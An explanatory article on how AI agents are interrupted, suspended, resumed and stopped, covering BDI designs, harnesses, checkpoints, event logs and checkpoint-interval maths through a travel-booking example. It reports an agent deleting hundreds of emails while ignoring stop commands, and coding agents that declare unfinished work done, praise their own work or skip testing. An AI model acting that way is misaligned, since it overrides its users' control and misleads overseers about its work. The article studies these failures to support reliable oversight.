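# Interrupting and resuming plans in AI agents

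## What it means to interrupt a plan and resume it

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. Before it finishes, a person may change their mind, a more urgent job may come in, or the machine running the agent may crash. Researchers in robotics and software agents have studied what an agent should do when it is interrupted, and whether and how it should resume the task, since at least the early 1990s. These questions have become more pressing since 2025 because agents built from language models now work for long stretches with access to people's files, inboxes and money.

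### A trip in six steps

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008), in *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, follow an office worker, Alice, whose software assistant takes on the goal of booking her travel to a conference. Their assistant has to get authorisation, ask for quotes, register her and submit an invoice. With a flight payment and a hotel added, the plan runs:

1. Get travel authorisation from Alice's employer.
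2. Collect quotes.
3. Pay $500 for a flight.
4. Reserve a hotel.
5. Register for the conference.
6. Submit the invoice.

The goal is the state of affairs Alice wants, which is a booked trip. In *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015) give each goal a success condition and a failure condition. The plan is the set of steps by which the agent pursues the goal. Its pre-condition must hold when the agent picks the plan, and its in-condition must hold while the plan runs. Registration, for example, may need a live web session, and if the session times out, the agent can't simply continue filling in the form. A step can be a single action or a subgoal with plans of its own, so goals and plans form a tree in which a goal needs only one of its plans to succeed, while a plan needs all of its subgoals to succeed.

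Some steps have an external effect, which is a change outside the agent's own state. Saving quotes in the agent's notes is an internal change, but paying $500 from Alice's account is an external one that deleting the notes won't reverse. Asking for quotes also has an external effect, because someone in the travel office is now working on them.

Suppose the agent has just paid for the flight when Alice's laptop dies, and she tells it to buy a replacement today.

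The crudest response is to halt the travel booking and do nothing else about it. The money is gone, Alice has no hotel for the nights her flight commits her to, and nothing in the agent's state will cause it to return to the trip. Halting may also affect other people. If the laptop had died during step 2, the travel office would keep gathering quotes for a trip on hold. If it had died during step 1, the pending request could hold up other travel, because the company in Thangarajah and colleagues' hypothetical example bars a second authorisation request while one is outstanding.

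If the agent starts again from step 1 once the laptop is on its way, it asks for an authorisation Alice already has and then buys a second flight, so she has spent $1,000 on one journey. Starting again would be safer for a program that only computes something.

Continuing from step 4 avoids the second payment, but it assumes that nothing relevant has changed since the interruption. The laptop may have used up the travel budget, the authorisation may have lapsed, or the government may have advised against travel to that country. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the same dilemma for current agents, where restarting repeats completed work and continuing from outdated progress can carry old errors forward. To resume well, the agent has to find out which effects have already happened and whether the remaining steps still make sense.

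### Two ways of building an agent

Much of the careful work on suspension comes from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world and itself. Desires are states of the world it wants to bring about, and intentions are the means it has committed to. Harland and colleagues note that, in practice, designers work with goals and plans more than with desires and intentions. For example, an agent may desire to empty the ocean, but designers would not give it that as a goal.

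A BDI agent runs a loop of three phases:

- **Perceive.** The agent takes in changes in the world through its sensors or its messages, and updates its beliefs.
- **Deliberate.** It reviews its goals and plans in the light of the new beliefs. It may adopt a goal, reorder several, or suspend one.
- **Act.** It carries out some actions from its current plans, any of which may fail.

The agent receives Alice's message about the laptop during perception and weighs the laptop against the trip during deliberation. In Harland and colleagues' design, suspending and aborting take precedence over ordinary deliberation and action, so the agent handles either one before it takes another step of the plan. The design is still in use. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) defines a formal vocabulary for BDI agents that developers can also use with language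 models.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program, called a harness, that turns it into an agent. The harness repeatedly prompts the model, performs any actions the model's answer calls for, and feeds the results back in until the task is finished. It performs these actions through tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment service. Joshi uses "step" for one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. A step of a plan is usually much bigger. Collecting quotes, for example, might take dozens of requests.

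Joshi treats the model's reply as a request that the harness may or may not grant. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, likewise make the harness responsible for where state is stored, how the agent recovers from failures and when execution may stop. Ordinary software engineering around the model can therefore provide much of what people want from an interruptible agent. But the model and the harness aren't completely separate. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, which makes the harness part of how the agent behaves.

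The model also has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When a long task overflows it in Claude Code, a coding agent, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A BDI agent holds its plan as a data structure, so the program can look up the current step after an interruption. But a language-model agent may hold its plan only as sentences in a conversation, and a summary can omit the one recording that the flight is already paid for. One remedy is to keep a fuller record elsewhere. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, a log of everything that happened is stored outside both the context window and the harness.

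### What counts as an interrupt

Ismail and Shapiro, in *Conscious Error Recovery and Interrupt Handling*, define an interrupt as an event that causes an agent to change its intentions or its actions. They require three components: the event, a reaction to it, and a non-empty set of ongoing processes. In their example, a robot is busy with several things when its battery runs low. The low battery is the event, and the trip to the charging station is the reaction. An idle robot would also react to a low battery, but this would not be an interrupt because the robot would have no ongoing processes.

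The definition is broad enough to include a human operator's order to stop, since the event can be an instruction and the reaction can consist entirely of stopping one of the processes. It also includes errors, where the event is the failure of one of the agent's own acts. In Alice's case, the event is her message, the reaction is buying the laptop, and the ongoing process is the travel booking.

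An interruption is harder to handle during an action than between actions. Ismail and Shapiro have their robot pick up a block, go to a table and put the block down. If the battery runs low just after the robot has picked up the block, it only has to revise what it intends to do next. If the battery runs low while the robot is moving, it may have to stop partway through an action. Similarly, Alice's agent can handle her message easily if it arrives between the flight and hotel bookings, but much less easily if the agent has sent the airline a payment request and received no confirmation. Harland and colleagues avoid the harder case by assuming that basic actions are atomic, meaning that the agent lets a running action finish before it stops. That assumption seems reasonable for a payment that takes a second, but less so for a command that spends ten minutes deleting files.

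Ismail and Shapiro say that any interrupt handler should have the agent do the more important act first without forgetting the other. Which act is more important depends on the situation. A robot already standing at the table should put the block down before it goes to recharge, and an agent a few seconds from confirming a hotel can confirm it first, provided it still remembers the laptop.

They also say that once the reaction is complete, the agent should resume what it was doing. Harland and colleagues disagree. In their design, the agent has to reconsider whether a suspended task is still worth pursuing before resuming it. The two rules will mostly lead to the same result for a robot back from twenty minutes at the charger, but the second is clearly better for a trip that has been on hold for a month.

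### Five operations behind one word

Someone who asks to "interrupt the agent" may want one of several operations. Harland and colleagues distinguish between dropping, aborting and suspending a task. Language-model agents have also made it common to redirect an agent with new instructions or recover it after a crash.

| Operation | What happens to the task | Alice's trip, interrupted after step 3 |
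|---|---|---|
| Drop | It ends for good, with no clean-up | The agent abandons the trip and leaves the flight booked |
| Abort | It ends for good, after a clean-up procedure | The agent cancels the flight if the fare allows and gives up the authorisation |
| Suspend | It halts, with clean-up if needed, and may resume later | The agent records that steps 1 to 3 are complete and sets the rest aside |
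| Redirect | It continues under changed instructions | Alice wants to fly home a day later, and the agent keeps whatever still fits |
| Recover from a crash | It continues after a failure that nobody chose | A new process reads the log and works out whether the $500 went out |

Dropping a goal is fine when it has already succeeded, has become irrelevant, or must give way at once to an emergency. Otherwise, Harland and colleagues think aborting is generally better, and they complain that the "abort" in Jason and Jadex, two established BDI platforms, merely drops the goal. To clean up in their sense, the agent can take a further action that leaves things in a stable state, such as withdrawing a request that somebody is still processing. This seldom means running the plan backwards, because the agent's actions have changed the world and trying to undo them may be impossible or cause new harm.

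*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of redirection, in which the user adds a requirement, revises a mistaken one, or retracts one. Alice might ask for an aisle seat, correct the city, or say that the hotel no longer has to be near the venue. None of these resets the agent or its environment, and the progress already made is kept. Claude Code lets users either stop the agent or redirect it. Pressing the escape key cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting, while typing a correction queues a message that the model reads once the current tool calls finish.

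An easy way to redirect an agent is to stop the run, edit the instructions and start over. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) calls this inefficient, partly because it discards the partial work. A worse problem arises when some of the old run's work is still pending. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) observes that today's servers handle a revision by aborting the old requests and submitting new ones, and that the old run's outstanding work can still take effect unless something revokes its permission. If Alice changes her dates while a booking for the old dates is waiting to go out, she could end up with both bookings.

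Unlike the other four, a crash happens at a moment nobody chose. No clean-up procedure runs, and the record may break off in the middle of a step. In Anthropic's hosted service, a fresh harness fetches the log and continues from the last event in it. But the log may not include everything that happened, since the airline could have taken the money just before the crash. Developers also have no agreed meaning of "resume" to rely on. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares the documentation of several widely used agent frameworks. According to that documentation, CrewAI restores a run without repeating completed work, while LlamaIndex leaves developers to make earlier work safe to run again. If a developer misreads the documentation, Alice could pay twice.

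### Why overseers care

Interruption is how people correct an agent once they have stopped checking each of its actions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic looked at millions of interactions and found that experienced users let the agent run on its own for longer, in the top cases for more than forty minutes, but also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. These users have replaced many small approvals with an occasional interruption, which only works if the agent stops reliably and they don't lose the work it has already done.

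Attempts to interrupt an agent don't always work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had an agent program named OpenClaw connected to her email. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of messages, that her remote commands failed to stop it, and that she had to intervene physically. She had told the agent to seek approval first. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives her explanation that the instruction disappeared when the harness compacted the context. If she is right, the agent lost this safeguard during a routine process, before anyone had reason to stop it.

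When a person stops a task, it also has to stay stopped. Crash recovery restarts unfinished work, and a task that a person halted on purpose can look the same in the log as one that a crash cut short. Joshi describes a harness failure in which a crash marker survives a deliberate stop and the next restart continues the stopped work, but marks this case as believed rather than tested. Joshi did test another failure. In three runs out of three, Joshi interrupted a thirty-second command in a harness Joshi had built, and the harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion". The command actually ran to the end, but a person reading that report would have had no reason to check.

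## Recording what is done and where to resume

Before Alice's agent turns to the laptop, it has to save enough information for itself, or a fresh copy of itself, to carry on with the trip later. To reserve the hotel, the agent needs not only its place in the plan (step 4) but also the flight's arrival date, the budget and some reason to believe that the flight exists.

### What the record has to hold

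Just after paying for the flight, the agent could write a record like this one (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry for Alice's trip |
|---|---|
| Completed steps, with evidence | Step 1: authorisation TR-118, in an email from the travel office. Step 2: three quotes, in a saved file. Step 3: $500 paid, with the airline's booking reference and a card receipt |
| Resume point | Start of step 4, with no hotel request sent yet |
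| Values | Arrival 9 June, departure 12 June, hotel limit $180 a night |
| Pending waits | The airline will email the ticket within 24 hours |
| Assumptions | The travel budget still covers the hotel and the fee. The authorisation runs until 30 June. The conference dates stand |
| Approvals held | The employer's approval for this trip. Alice's approval for one flight at up to $500, now used |
| Files and tools | Quotes in the trip folder. Browser logged in to the airline's site. Registration form not yet opened |

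A tick beside step 3 would tell the agent only that an earlier run marked the payment as done. With the booking reference, the agent can check with the airline whether the payment went through. The note "no hotel request sent yet" also helps, because it distinguishes a step that never started from one that a crash interrupted.

A pending wait is easy to forget because the agent isn't acting on it. Harland and colleagues give an example in which an agent helps Alice submit a paper. In separate steps, it sends her manager a clearance request, waits for the reply, and confirms that the reply was positive. If it is interrupted while waiting, it has to remember that it sent the request and that the manager hasn't replied.

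The assumptions overlap with the in-conditions that a BDI designer attaches to a plan, but a designer writing a general travel plan won't foresee that a broken laptop might use up the budget. The agent has to record that kind of assumption as it works so that it knows what to check when it returns. Approvals need their own entry because Alice's permission to buy one flight doesn't cover a second. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the system software underneath language-model agents, saves permissions and pending model actions in its checkpoints along with the messages, so they aren't recorded only as text in a conversation.

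The last row will go out of date first, because the airline's site will probably have logged the agent out by the time it returns. The agent should expect to log in again.

### Trees, stacks and cascades

A BDI agent produces part of this record as it runs. Harland and colleagues draw the goal-plan tree with each node marked as completed, executing or still to come. Partway through the paper submission, the agent has obtained a paper number and tracked Alice's abstract until it was finished. It is seeking clearance and tracking her writing in parallel, and it has yet to handle the submission itself. A single point to resume from couldn't represent this state, because execution has to continue in two places.

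The agent holds its current commitments in intention stacks. Each stack lists, in order, a top-level goal, the plan chosen for it, the subgoal the plan has reached, and the current action. After an interruption, the agent can use the stack to find both the next action and the purpose it serves.

Harland and colleagues tag each task as active, inactive or suspended. The agent doesn't work on inactive or suspended tasks, but "suspended" also means that it has finished suspending the task properly. If the agent crashed while suspending a task, the tag would show that some clean-up might remain.

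A "completed" mark includes no supporting evidence, however, and it can stop being true. Alice's company lets only active work hold a clearance request, so when she puts the paper on hold, the agent cancels the request it sent earlier. The node for sending the request is still marked complete, and an agent that relied on the mark would wait for a reply that will never come. In Harland and colleagues' design, a procedure attached to the plan sends the request again on resumption. This works if the designer anticipated the problem. The tree also has to be saved to disk, since a crash erases anything held only in memory.

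Ismail and Shapiro have their agent store the steps that remain. It performs a sequence of acts through a construct they call a cascade, which works as follows:

1. The agent adopts a belief of the form "when the goal of the first act is achieved, perform the cascade of the remaining acts".
2. It performs the first act.
3. When it perceives that the goal of that act has been achieved, it starts the cascade of the remaining acts and discards the belief.

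Before paying for the flight, Alice's agent would come to believe that once the flight is booked, it should reserve the hotel, register her and submit the invoice. Her message about the laptop doesn't change that belief. When the airline's confirmation arrives, the rest of the trip becomes due again, and the agent ranks it against the laptop by priority. If the payment fails, the flight is never booked, so the agent doesn't reserve a hotel for a trip Alice can't make. Ismail and Shapiro call such an agent pessimistic because it expects that any act may fail and moves on only after learning that the last one succeeded.

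The cascade doesn't record completed steps. After the flight is booked, it contains only the three remaining steps. The price and booking reference, which the agent would need to cancel the trip later, survive only if the agent stored them among its other beliefs. A cascade can also stall if the airline's confirmation goes to a spam folder, because the condition that depends on it never fires even though the agent has paid for the flight.

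### Snapshots

A harness that copies everything doesn't have to choose what to record. It saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the agent's entire state at one moment, and loads it to resume. For a language-model agent, the harness holds part of that state: the conversation and the position in the workflow. The sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent runs code, holds the agent's files and any programs it has started, along with those programs' memory.

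Many checkpoints save only the state that the harness keeps. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 checkpoint systems for agents and classifies them by what they restore. The frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save state such as conversation history, workflow progress and pending steps, but not the workspace or running programs. Suppose Alice's agent saves such a checkpoint, adds the flight to her expenses spreadsheet and then crashes. When it resumes, the spreadsheet still includes the flight, but the restored conversation has no record of the edit, so the agent will add the flight again unless it checks the file first. LangGraph also reruns every part of the workflow after the checkpoint, including model calls and tool calls.

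*AgentRewind* (2026) closes part of this gap by pairing each saved point in the conversation with a commit in git, a program that records successive versions of a folder. The system keeps its own git repository outside the workspace so that it doesn't interfere with one the task may be using. To return to a saved point, the system deletes files the agent has created since then and restores those the agent changed or deleted. It checks for these changes only in the paths it tracks, and a git commit can't contain a running program.

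*DeltaBox* (2026) notes that snapshots of a process or a virtual machine capture memory but not files, so the files need a separate snapshot that matches the memory. It reports that E2B, a sandbox built on virtual machines, takes about 1.07 seconds per checkpoint, during which the agent can't respond. A simpler method copies the files and keeps no process state. Restoring from that copy takes 14.2 seconds, with 4% spent copying, 45% restarting the agent and reloading its indexes, and 51% rerunning earlier actions. The simpler method therefore shifts much of the delay from saving to restoring. Rerunning the earlier actions would also repeat any purchases among them.

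Another option is to make sure that no important program is running at the moment of saving. *TenonAgent* (2026) throws a sandbox away and rebuilds it later only if the workflow meets four conditions:

- The harness's controller holds all workflow progress and conversation history outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a fresh process and needs no background program, open connection or live interpreter from an earlier one.
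- Everything that must survive between actions lies in designated folders.
- The current action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded their outcomes.

If an agent has started a server that it will need later, the controller leaves the sandbox running. That seems the right default, because a sandbox rebuilt without the server would appear to work until the agent tried to use the server.

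Even a snapshot that captures the conversation, files and memory together can't reverse an external effect. *Agent libOS* therefore keeps its history of external effects when it restores an older state, so going back to a point before step 3 doesn't erase the record of the payment.

### Event logs

An append-only log grows by one entry whenever something happens, and the program never alters earlier entries. Anthropic built Managed Agents, the hosted service mentioned earlier, around such a log after a less robust first design. Originally the log, the harness and the sandbox shared one container, which is a packaged environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers couldn't easily tell a harness bug from a network fault. Anthropic then separated the three parts:

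1. As the agent works, the harness adds each event to the session log with `emitEvent(id, event)`.
2. If the harness crashes, the service starts a new one with `wake(sessionId)`.
3. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event.
4. When the agent needs an earlier detail, the harness calls `getEvents()` for a chosen stretch of the log, such as the events leading up to a payment.

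If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model. If the model retries, the service can build a new container from a standard recipe.

One reason to keep a log is that compaction permanently discards details before anyone knows which ones later steps will need. The authorisation number from step 1 might seem irrelevant during the hotel search but be required on the invoice in step 6. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, a talk based on their work at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) add that summaries can drift as well as lose detail. A harness with a full log can still give the model a summary, and can retrieve the authorisation number from the log when the invoice requires it.

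A log has drawbacks too. The agent has to work out the current state from a history of entries. For example, an early entry may give a hotel limit of $180 that Alice raised to $220 forty entries later. A long log also won't fit in the context window, so the harness still has to choose what the model reads, although it can correct a bad choice later. The log doesn't contain the sandbox either. A new container built from the standard recipe won't include a spreadsheet that existed only in the old one, even if the log records every edit.

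The code that rebuilds a session from stored history can also be faulty. In a report on problems with Claude Code, Anthropic describes a bug that repeatedly dropped earlier "thinking blocks", the model's recorded reasoning, from requests in stale sessions. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the engineers took more than a week to find its cause, partly because it appeared only in a corner case. Resumption code is prone to such failures because developers mostly test with fresh sessions.

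### Progress files and feature lists

The agent can also write notes for its successor. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a harness for software projects too large for one context window. It compares such projects to ones staffed by engineers working in shifts, who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. An initialising agent runs once and leaves a start-up script, a progress file, a first git commit and a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries. Each entry had a description of the feature, steps for testing it, and a field that initially marked it as failing.

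Prabaker and Wilson set out what every later session does:

1. It finds its working directory and reads the progress record.
2. It runs the start-up script and a quick test, to confirm that the existing application still works.
3. It picks one feature that doesn't yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, the agent commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
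6. If others remain, a new session begins with an empty context.

The feature list thus shows an agent where to resume and what counts as finished. Anthropic's team chose JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. Anthropic's prompting guide from October 2025 likewise recommends structured files for test results and task status, free text for general notes, and git for a history with restorable checkpoints. Anthropic's guidance on long-running tasks also recommends recording which approaches failed and why. Finished code rarely shows this, and without a record, a new session may spend an hour on an idea that the previous one had ruled out.

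Alice's trip would fit into a six-item list, but the items would be harder to check than a coding agent's. A coding agent can rerun a test repeatedly, but the travel agent can't check whether it has paid for a flight by paying again. Its list needs a read-only check, such as looking up the booking.

Notes like these contain only what the model thought to write down. If it misunderstood something, the next session starts with the same misunderstanding and has no conversation to check it against. In a 2026 follow-up on harness design, Anthropic describes this as a drawback of context resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty window and a handoff file. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, even with compaction, it tended to wrap up work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked that habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets. Whether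 resets are worthwhile therefore depends on the model, but a durable record is useful with any model because machines crash and people change their minds.

### When "done" is wrong

Anthropic designed the November harness in response to two failures. In one, the agent tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context midway, so the agent in the next session had to guess what a half-built, undocumented feature was supposed to do. In the other, an agent in a later session saw that much of the application existed and declared the job done. It could see from the code what had been built, but it had no list of what was missing.

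A list of failing features helps keep an agent from declaring a project finished too early, but only if the agent marks the features accurately. Prabaker and Wilson describe interfaces with buttons that look finished but do nothing. In Anthropic's follow-up, a single agent built a game maker whose characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to any key press. Anthropic also found that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre.

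*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a developer's log of 64 incidents with a coding agent. In the largest category, with 31 incidents, the agent put speed ahead of verification, for example by shipping without testing. Another 19 are labeled as breaking a rule that the agent could explain and had already been corrected on. One person's incident log can't show how often such failures happen, because it leaves out the sessions that went well. But it suggests that adding "test before marking as done" to the progress file won't solve the problem.

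Anthropic addressed this by having a separate agent judge the results. Before each block of work, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean, with 27 criteria for the game maker's level editor alone. The evaluator then tested the running application by clicking through it. It needed some tuning, because early versions found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the builder could do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones.

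Claude Code has a goals feature with a separate evaluator. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that, according to Anthropic's documentation, good completion conditions usually include a measurable end state and a stated way to prove it has been reached. For example, "Register for the conference" would become "the organiser's site lists Alice as registered, and the agent has saved the confirmation number".

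*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into the record. The agent operates desktop software, and its saved state has three parts: the requirements of the current subgoal, useful values such as file paths, and verified evidence. Each requirement is marked pending, verified or invalidated. A planner chooses a subgoal, an actor attempts it, and a verifier inspects the result. Only the verifier's decision can change a requirement's status, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the status stays the same.

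In one StructAgent example, the agent has to extract an image from a document and set it as the desktop wallpaper. The actor appeared to export the image, but the verifier found no such file and left the requirement pending. After a further check found the image on disk, the verifier accepted the step and the planner moved on to the wallpaper. StructAgent advances on confirmed success, as a cascade does, but it also keeps the evidence and can change a requirement's status to "invalidated" if later events mean it is no longer met.

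The results support the design, with some qualifications. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, StructAgent raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%. But Agent S3, a harness without this kind of verified state, reached 60.2% with the same model, so much of the gain may come from using any decent harness. In a comparison using 354 runs, Wu and colleagues' verifier recognised 81% of the completed tasks, while one that looks only at screenshots recognised 67%. The structured evidence would therefore spare an agent from redoing some finished work, but a "done" verdict was about equally likely to be correct with either verifier.

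Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs and found that the verifier was the main cause of failure in 30% of them. It sometimes accepted weak evidence and sometimes did not detect that a later action had undone an earlier success. They argue that their record lets an agent resume without replaying its history. That is plausible, but their main experiments measure how often tasks succeed rather than how well an interrupted task continues. The record also has no separate place for approvals or pending waits, both of which Alice's trip requires.

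### How often to save

Every save takes time, but an interrupted agent may have to redo any work it did since the last save. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) shows how to balance the two for jobs on mainframe computers.

Let C be the time a save takes, M the mean time between interruptions, and T the working time between saves. The agent spends about C/T of its time on saving. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves and so destroys T/2 of work, once every M. The fraction of time lost is therefore roughly

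C/T + T/(2M)

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, use an equation of this form, with an added recovery time that doesn't depend on T. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives

T = √(2CM)

Young reached the same result through a longer derivation. He treated failures as random events with a constant average rate, calculated the expected loss exactly, and then simplified by assuming that a save is much shorter than the time between failures.

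If a save takes 2 seconds and an interruption comes every 7,200 seconds, or two hours, the best interval is √28,800, which is about 170 seconds. The total overhead is then about 2.4%, split evenly between saving and repeated work. Other intervals compare as follows:

| Time between saves | Spent saving | Spent repeating work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
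| 85 seconds | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 170 seconds | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 340 seconds | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 20 minutes | 0.2% | 8.3% | 8.5% |

Getting the interval wrong by a factor of two makes a difference of only about half a percentage point. This is reassuring, because few developers will know how often their agents get interrupted.

Young gave the example of an IBM installation that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, and he recommended saving every 21 minutes. He added that an operator who can save only at the end of a step should treat the calculated interval as a target. Agents usually have to wait for the end of a step too, because a save in the middle of a tool call may capture a half-written file.

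Real interruptions aren't evenly random either. Young remarked that failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. People also interrupt an agent when they see it doing something wrong, or when they are about to go home. But *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula still works as a first approximation when failures follow some other distribution, provided the time between failures is long compared with the time it takes to save, detect an error and recover.

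A crash is obvious at once, but a hotel booked for the wrong night may go unnoticed for an hour, and by then the latest snapshot contains the mistake. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend keeping more than one snapshot.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapt the calculation to language models, where the failure is often in the model's own reasoning. If the harness checks the work only at the end of each segment, a mistake means repeating the whole segment, rather than half of it on average. The second term in the formula therefore doubles to T/M, and the best interval falls to √(CM), which would be 120 seconds with the figures above. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, their forecasts identified the best interval at every cost of checking they tried. Those tests relied on a program that could check each segment without a model call, and a travel booking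 has no such program.

All of these calculations assume that the agent can repeat lost work and loses only time by doing so. That is true of comparing quotes, but repeating a flight payment could mean paying $500 twice, which the formula doesn't account for. An agent that saves every 170 seconds should therefore make an extra save just before any payment and another as soon as it has the result. The first save can't show whether the payment went through, but when the agent resumes, it will know from that save to check with the airline before trying again.

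## Stopping a running plan and cleaning up

Suppose Alice's message about the laptop arrives while the agent is partway through step 4, reserving a hotel. The harness can stop the agent immediately, after the current action, or after the whole step. Waiting longer usually leaves less to clean up, but the agent does more after someone has told it to stop.

### Choosing a stopping place

Agent frameworks differ in when they let a developer stop a run. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes Eino, an open-source framework in which a developer can cancel an agent immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls. Cancelling a streamed run in OpenAI's Agents SDK stops it immediately by default, with an option to finish the current turn first. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds called super-steps. In each round, all the nodes (parts of the workflow)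 that are due to run do so, possibly in parallel. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* explains LangGraph's "drain" request, which lets the run finish the current super-step and save a checkpoint before it stops.

When to stop depends on what is running. A model call usually has no external effect until the harness acts on the reply, so abandoning one wastes only the text generated so far. But a tool call may be halfway through charging a customer's card. A sensible default is to cut off model calls at once and let short tool calls finish. It is harder to choose a default for long tool calls, because sometimes the call itself is the reason for stopping.

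Suppose that each step lasts 90 seconds and consists of nine ten-second actions, that the harness saves only at the end of a step, and that the stop order arrives at a random moment. The options then compare as follows:

| Stopping place | Average wait | Longest wait | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | None | None | 45 seconds of work on average, and perhaps the outcome of one action |
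| End of the current action | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | The step's finished actions, unless a log holds their results |
| End of the step | 45 seconds | 90 seconds | Nothing |

If the order arrives 20 seconds into a step, the harness can throw away 20 seconds of work or wait another 70.

Real steps vary in length, which makes the average wait longer than it would be if every step took the same time. Nine steps of 10 seconds and one of 810 seconds also average 90 seconds, but a stop order sent at a random time has a 90% chance of landing in the long one, and the average wait is 365 seconds. In general, the average wait is E[L²]/(2E[L]), where L is the length of a step and E denotes the average, so a few very long steps can account for most of it.

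The machine running the agent may not allow that much time. NVIDIA's *Graceful Shutdown* explains that Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, sends a stop signal, waits 30 seconds by default, and then kills the process. If each step takes 90 seconds, an agent stopped at a random time would finish its current step before the kill only a third of the time.

A developer can extend that grace period or make the steps shorter. LangGraph also lets the code inside a node check whether someone has requested a drain, so a node comparing fifty hotels could finish the current one and return early. None of this helps if a tool hangs, because the run may never reach the boundary. CloudWeGo therefore advises developers to always set a timeout, after which Eino switches to an immediate stop. LangChain gives similar advice, since a drain request never interrupts work that is already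 running.

A stop order can also arrive too late. With LangChain's *RunControl*, a run may finish naturally in the same round as the drain request. Eino reports to the caller whether the agent stopped as requested, was cut off after the timeout, or had already finished. The harness should pass this on to Alice, because "stopped" alone could mean that she has a hotel, has no hotel, or might have one.

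### What a mid-step kill loses

LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a workflow that runs node A and then node B. LangGraph saves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B. If something kills the run during B, the latest checkpoint contains A's output and lists B as the next node. When the run resumes, B starts again from the beginning.

Suppose step A collects hotel quotes, and step B chooses one, sends the reservation and emails Alice. If the plan is killed just after B sends the reservation, the checkpoint still shows B as not started. LangGraph discards whatever B had written to the agent's state, but the hotel keeps the booking, which is a much more serious problem than losing 45 seconds of computation.

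If several nodes were running in parallel, LangGraph keeps the results of those that had finished and reruns only the others. How much progress survives also depends on when LangGraph saves its checkpoints. In "sync" mode it saves each checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode it saves while the next step runs, so a crash can occasionally lose a checkpoint. In "exit" mode it saves only when the run ends. Developers who choose this mode for speed may not realise that killing the process loses all progress since the run began.

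In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, CxyZyr describes cancelling a LangGraph agent's run from outside so that users could stop it at any point and send a new message. The saved conversation was always missing some content afterwards. Another forum member explained that the cancelled node's output, including text it had already streamed, had never reached a checkpoint. A user could therefore refer to a sentence they had just read on screen, and the resumed agent would have no record of writing it.

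### When an immediate stop is right

An immediate stop is worth the inconsistent state when letting the agent continue would do more damage, as with Summer Yue's inbox. If an agent deletes two emails a second and reaches a boundary every 90 seconds, waiting for the next boundary loses 90 emails on average, while killing the agent leaves perhaps one deletion in doubt. The same applies to an agent that is sending money to a fraudster. An immediate stop is also better when the operator no longer trusts the software, because a boundary stop depends on that software reaching the boundary and acting on the request.

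Even an immediate stop may not end all the work a plan has started. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a way to contain faults in groups of agents, compares the stop controls of several frameworks and protocols. It finds that most ways of stopping work already under way depend on the recipient's cooperation, and that only killing a process forces it to stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancel message "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, attempts a cancellation but doesn't guarantee it. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations. If Alice's agent has already sent the reservation to a booking service, the service may still complete it after the agent is killed, with nothing running on Alice's side to receive the confirmation.

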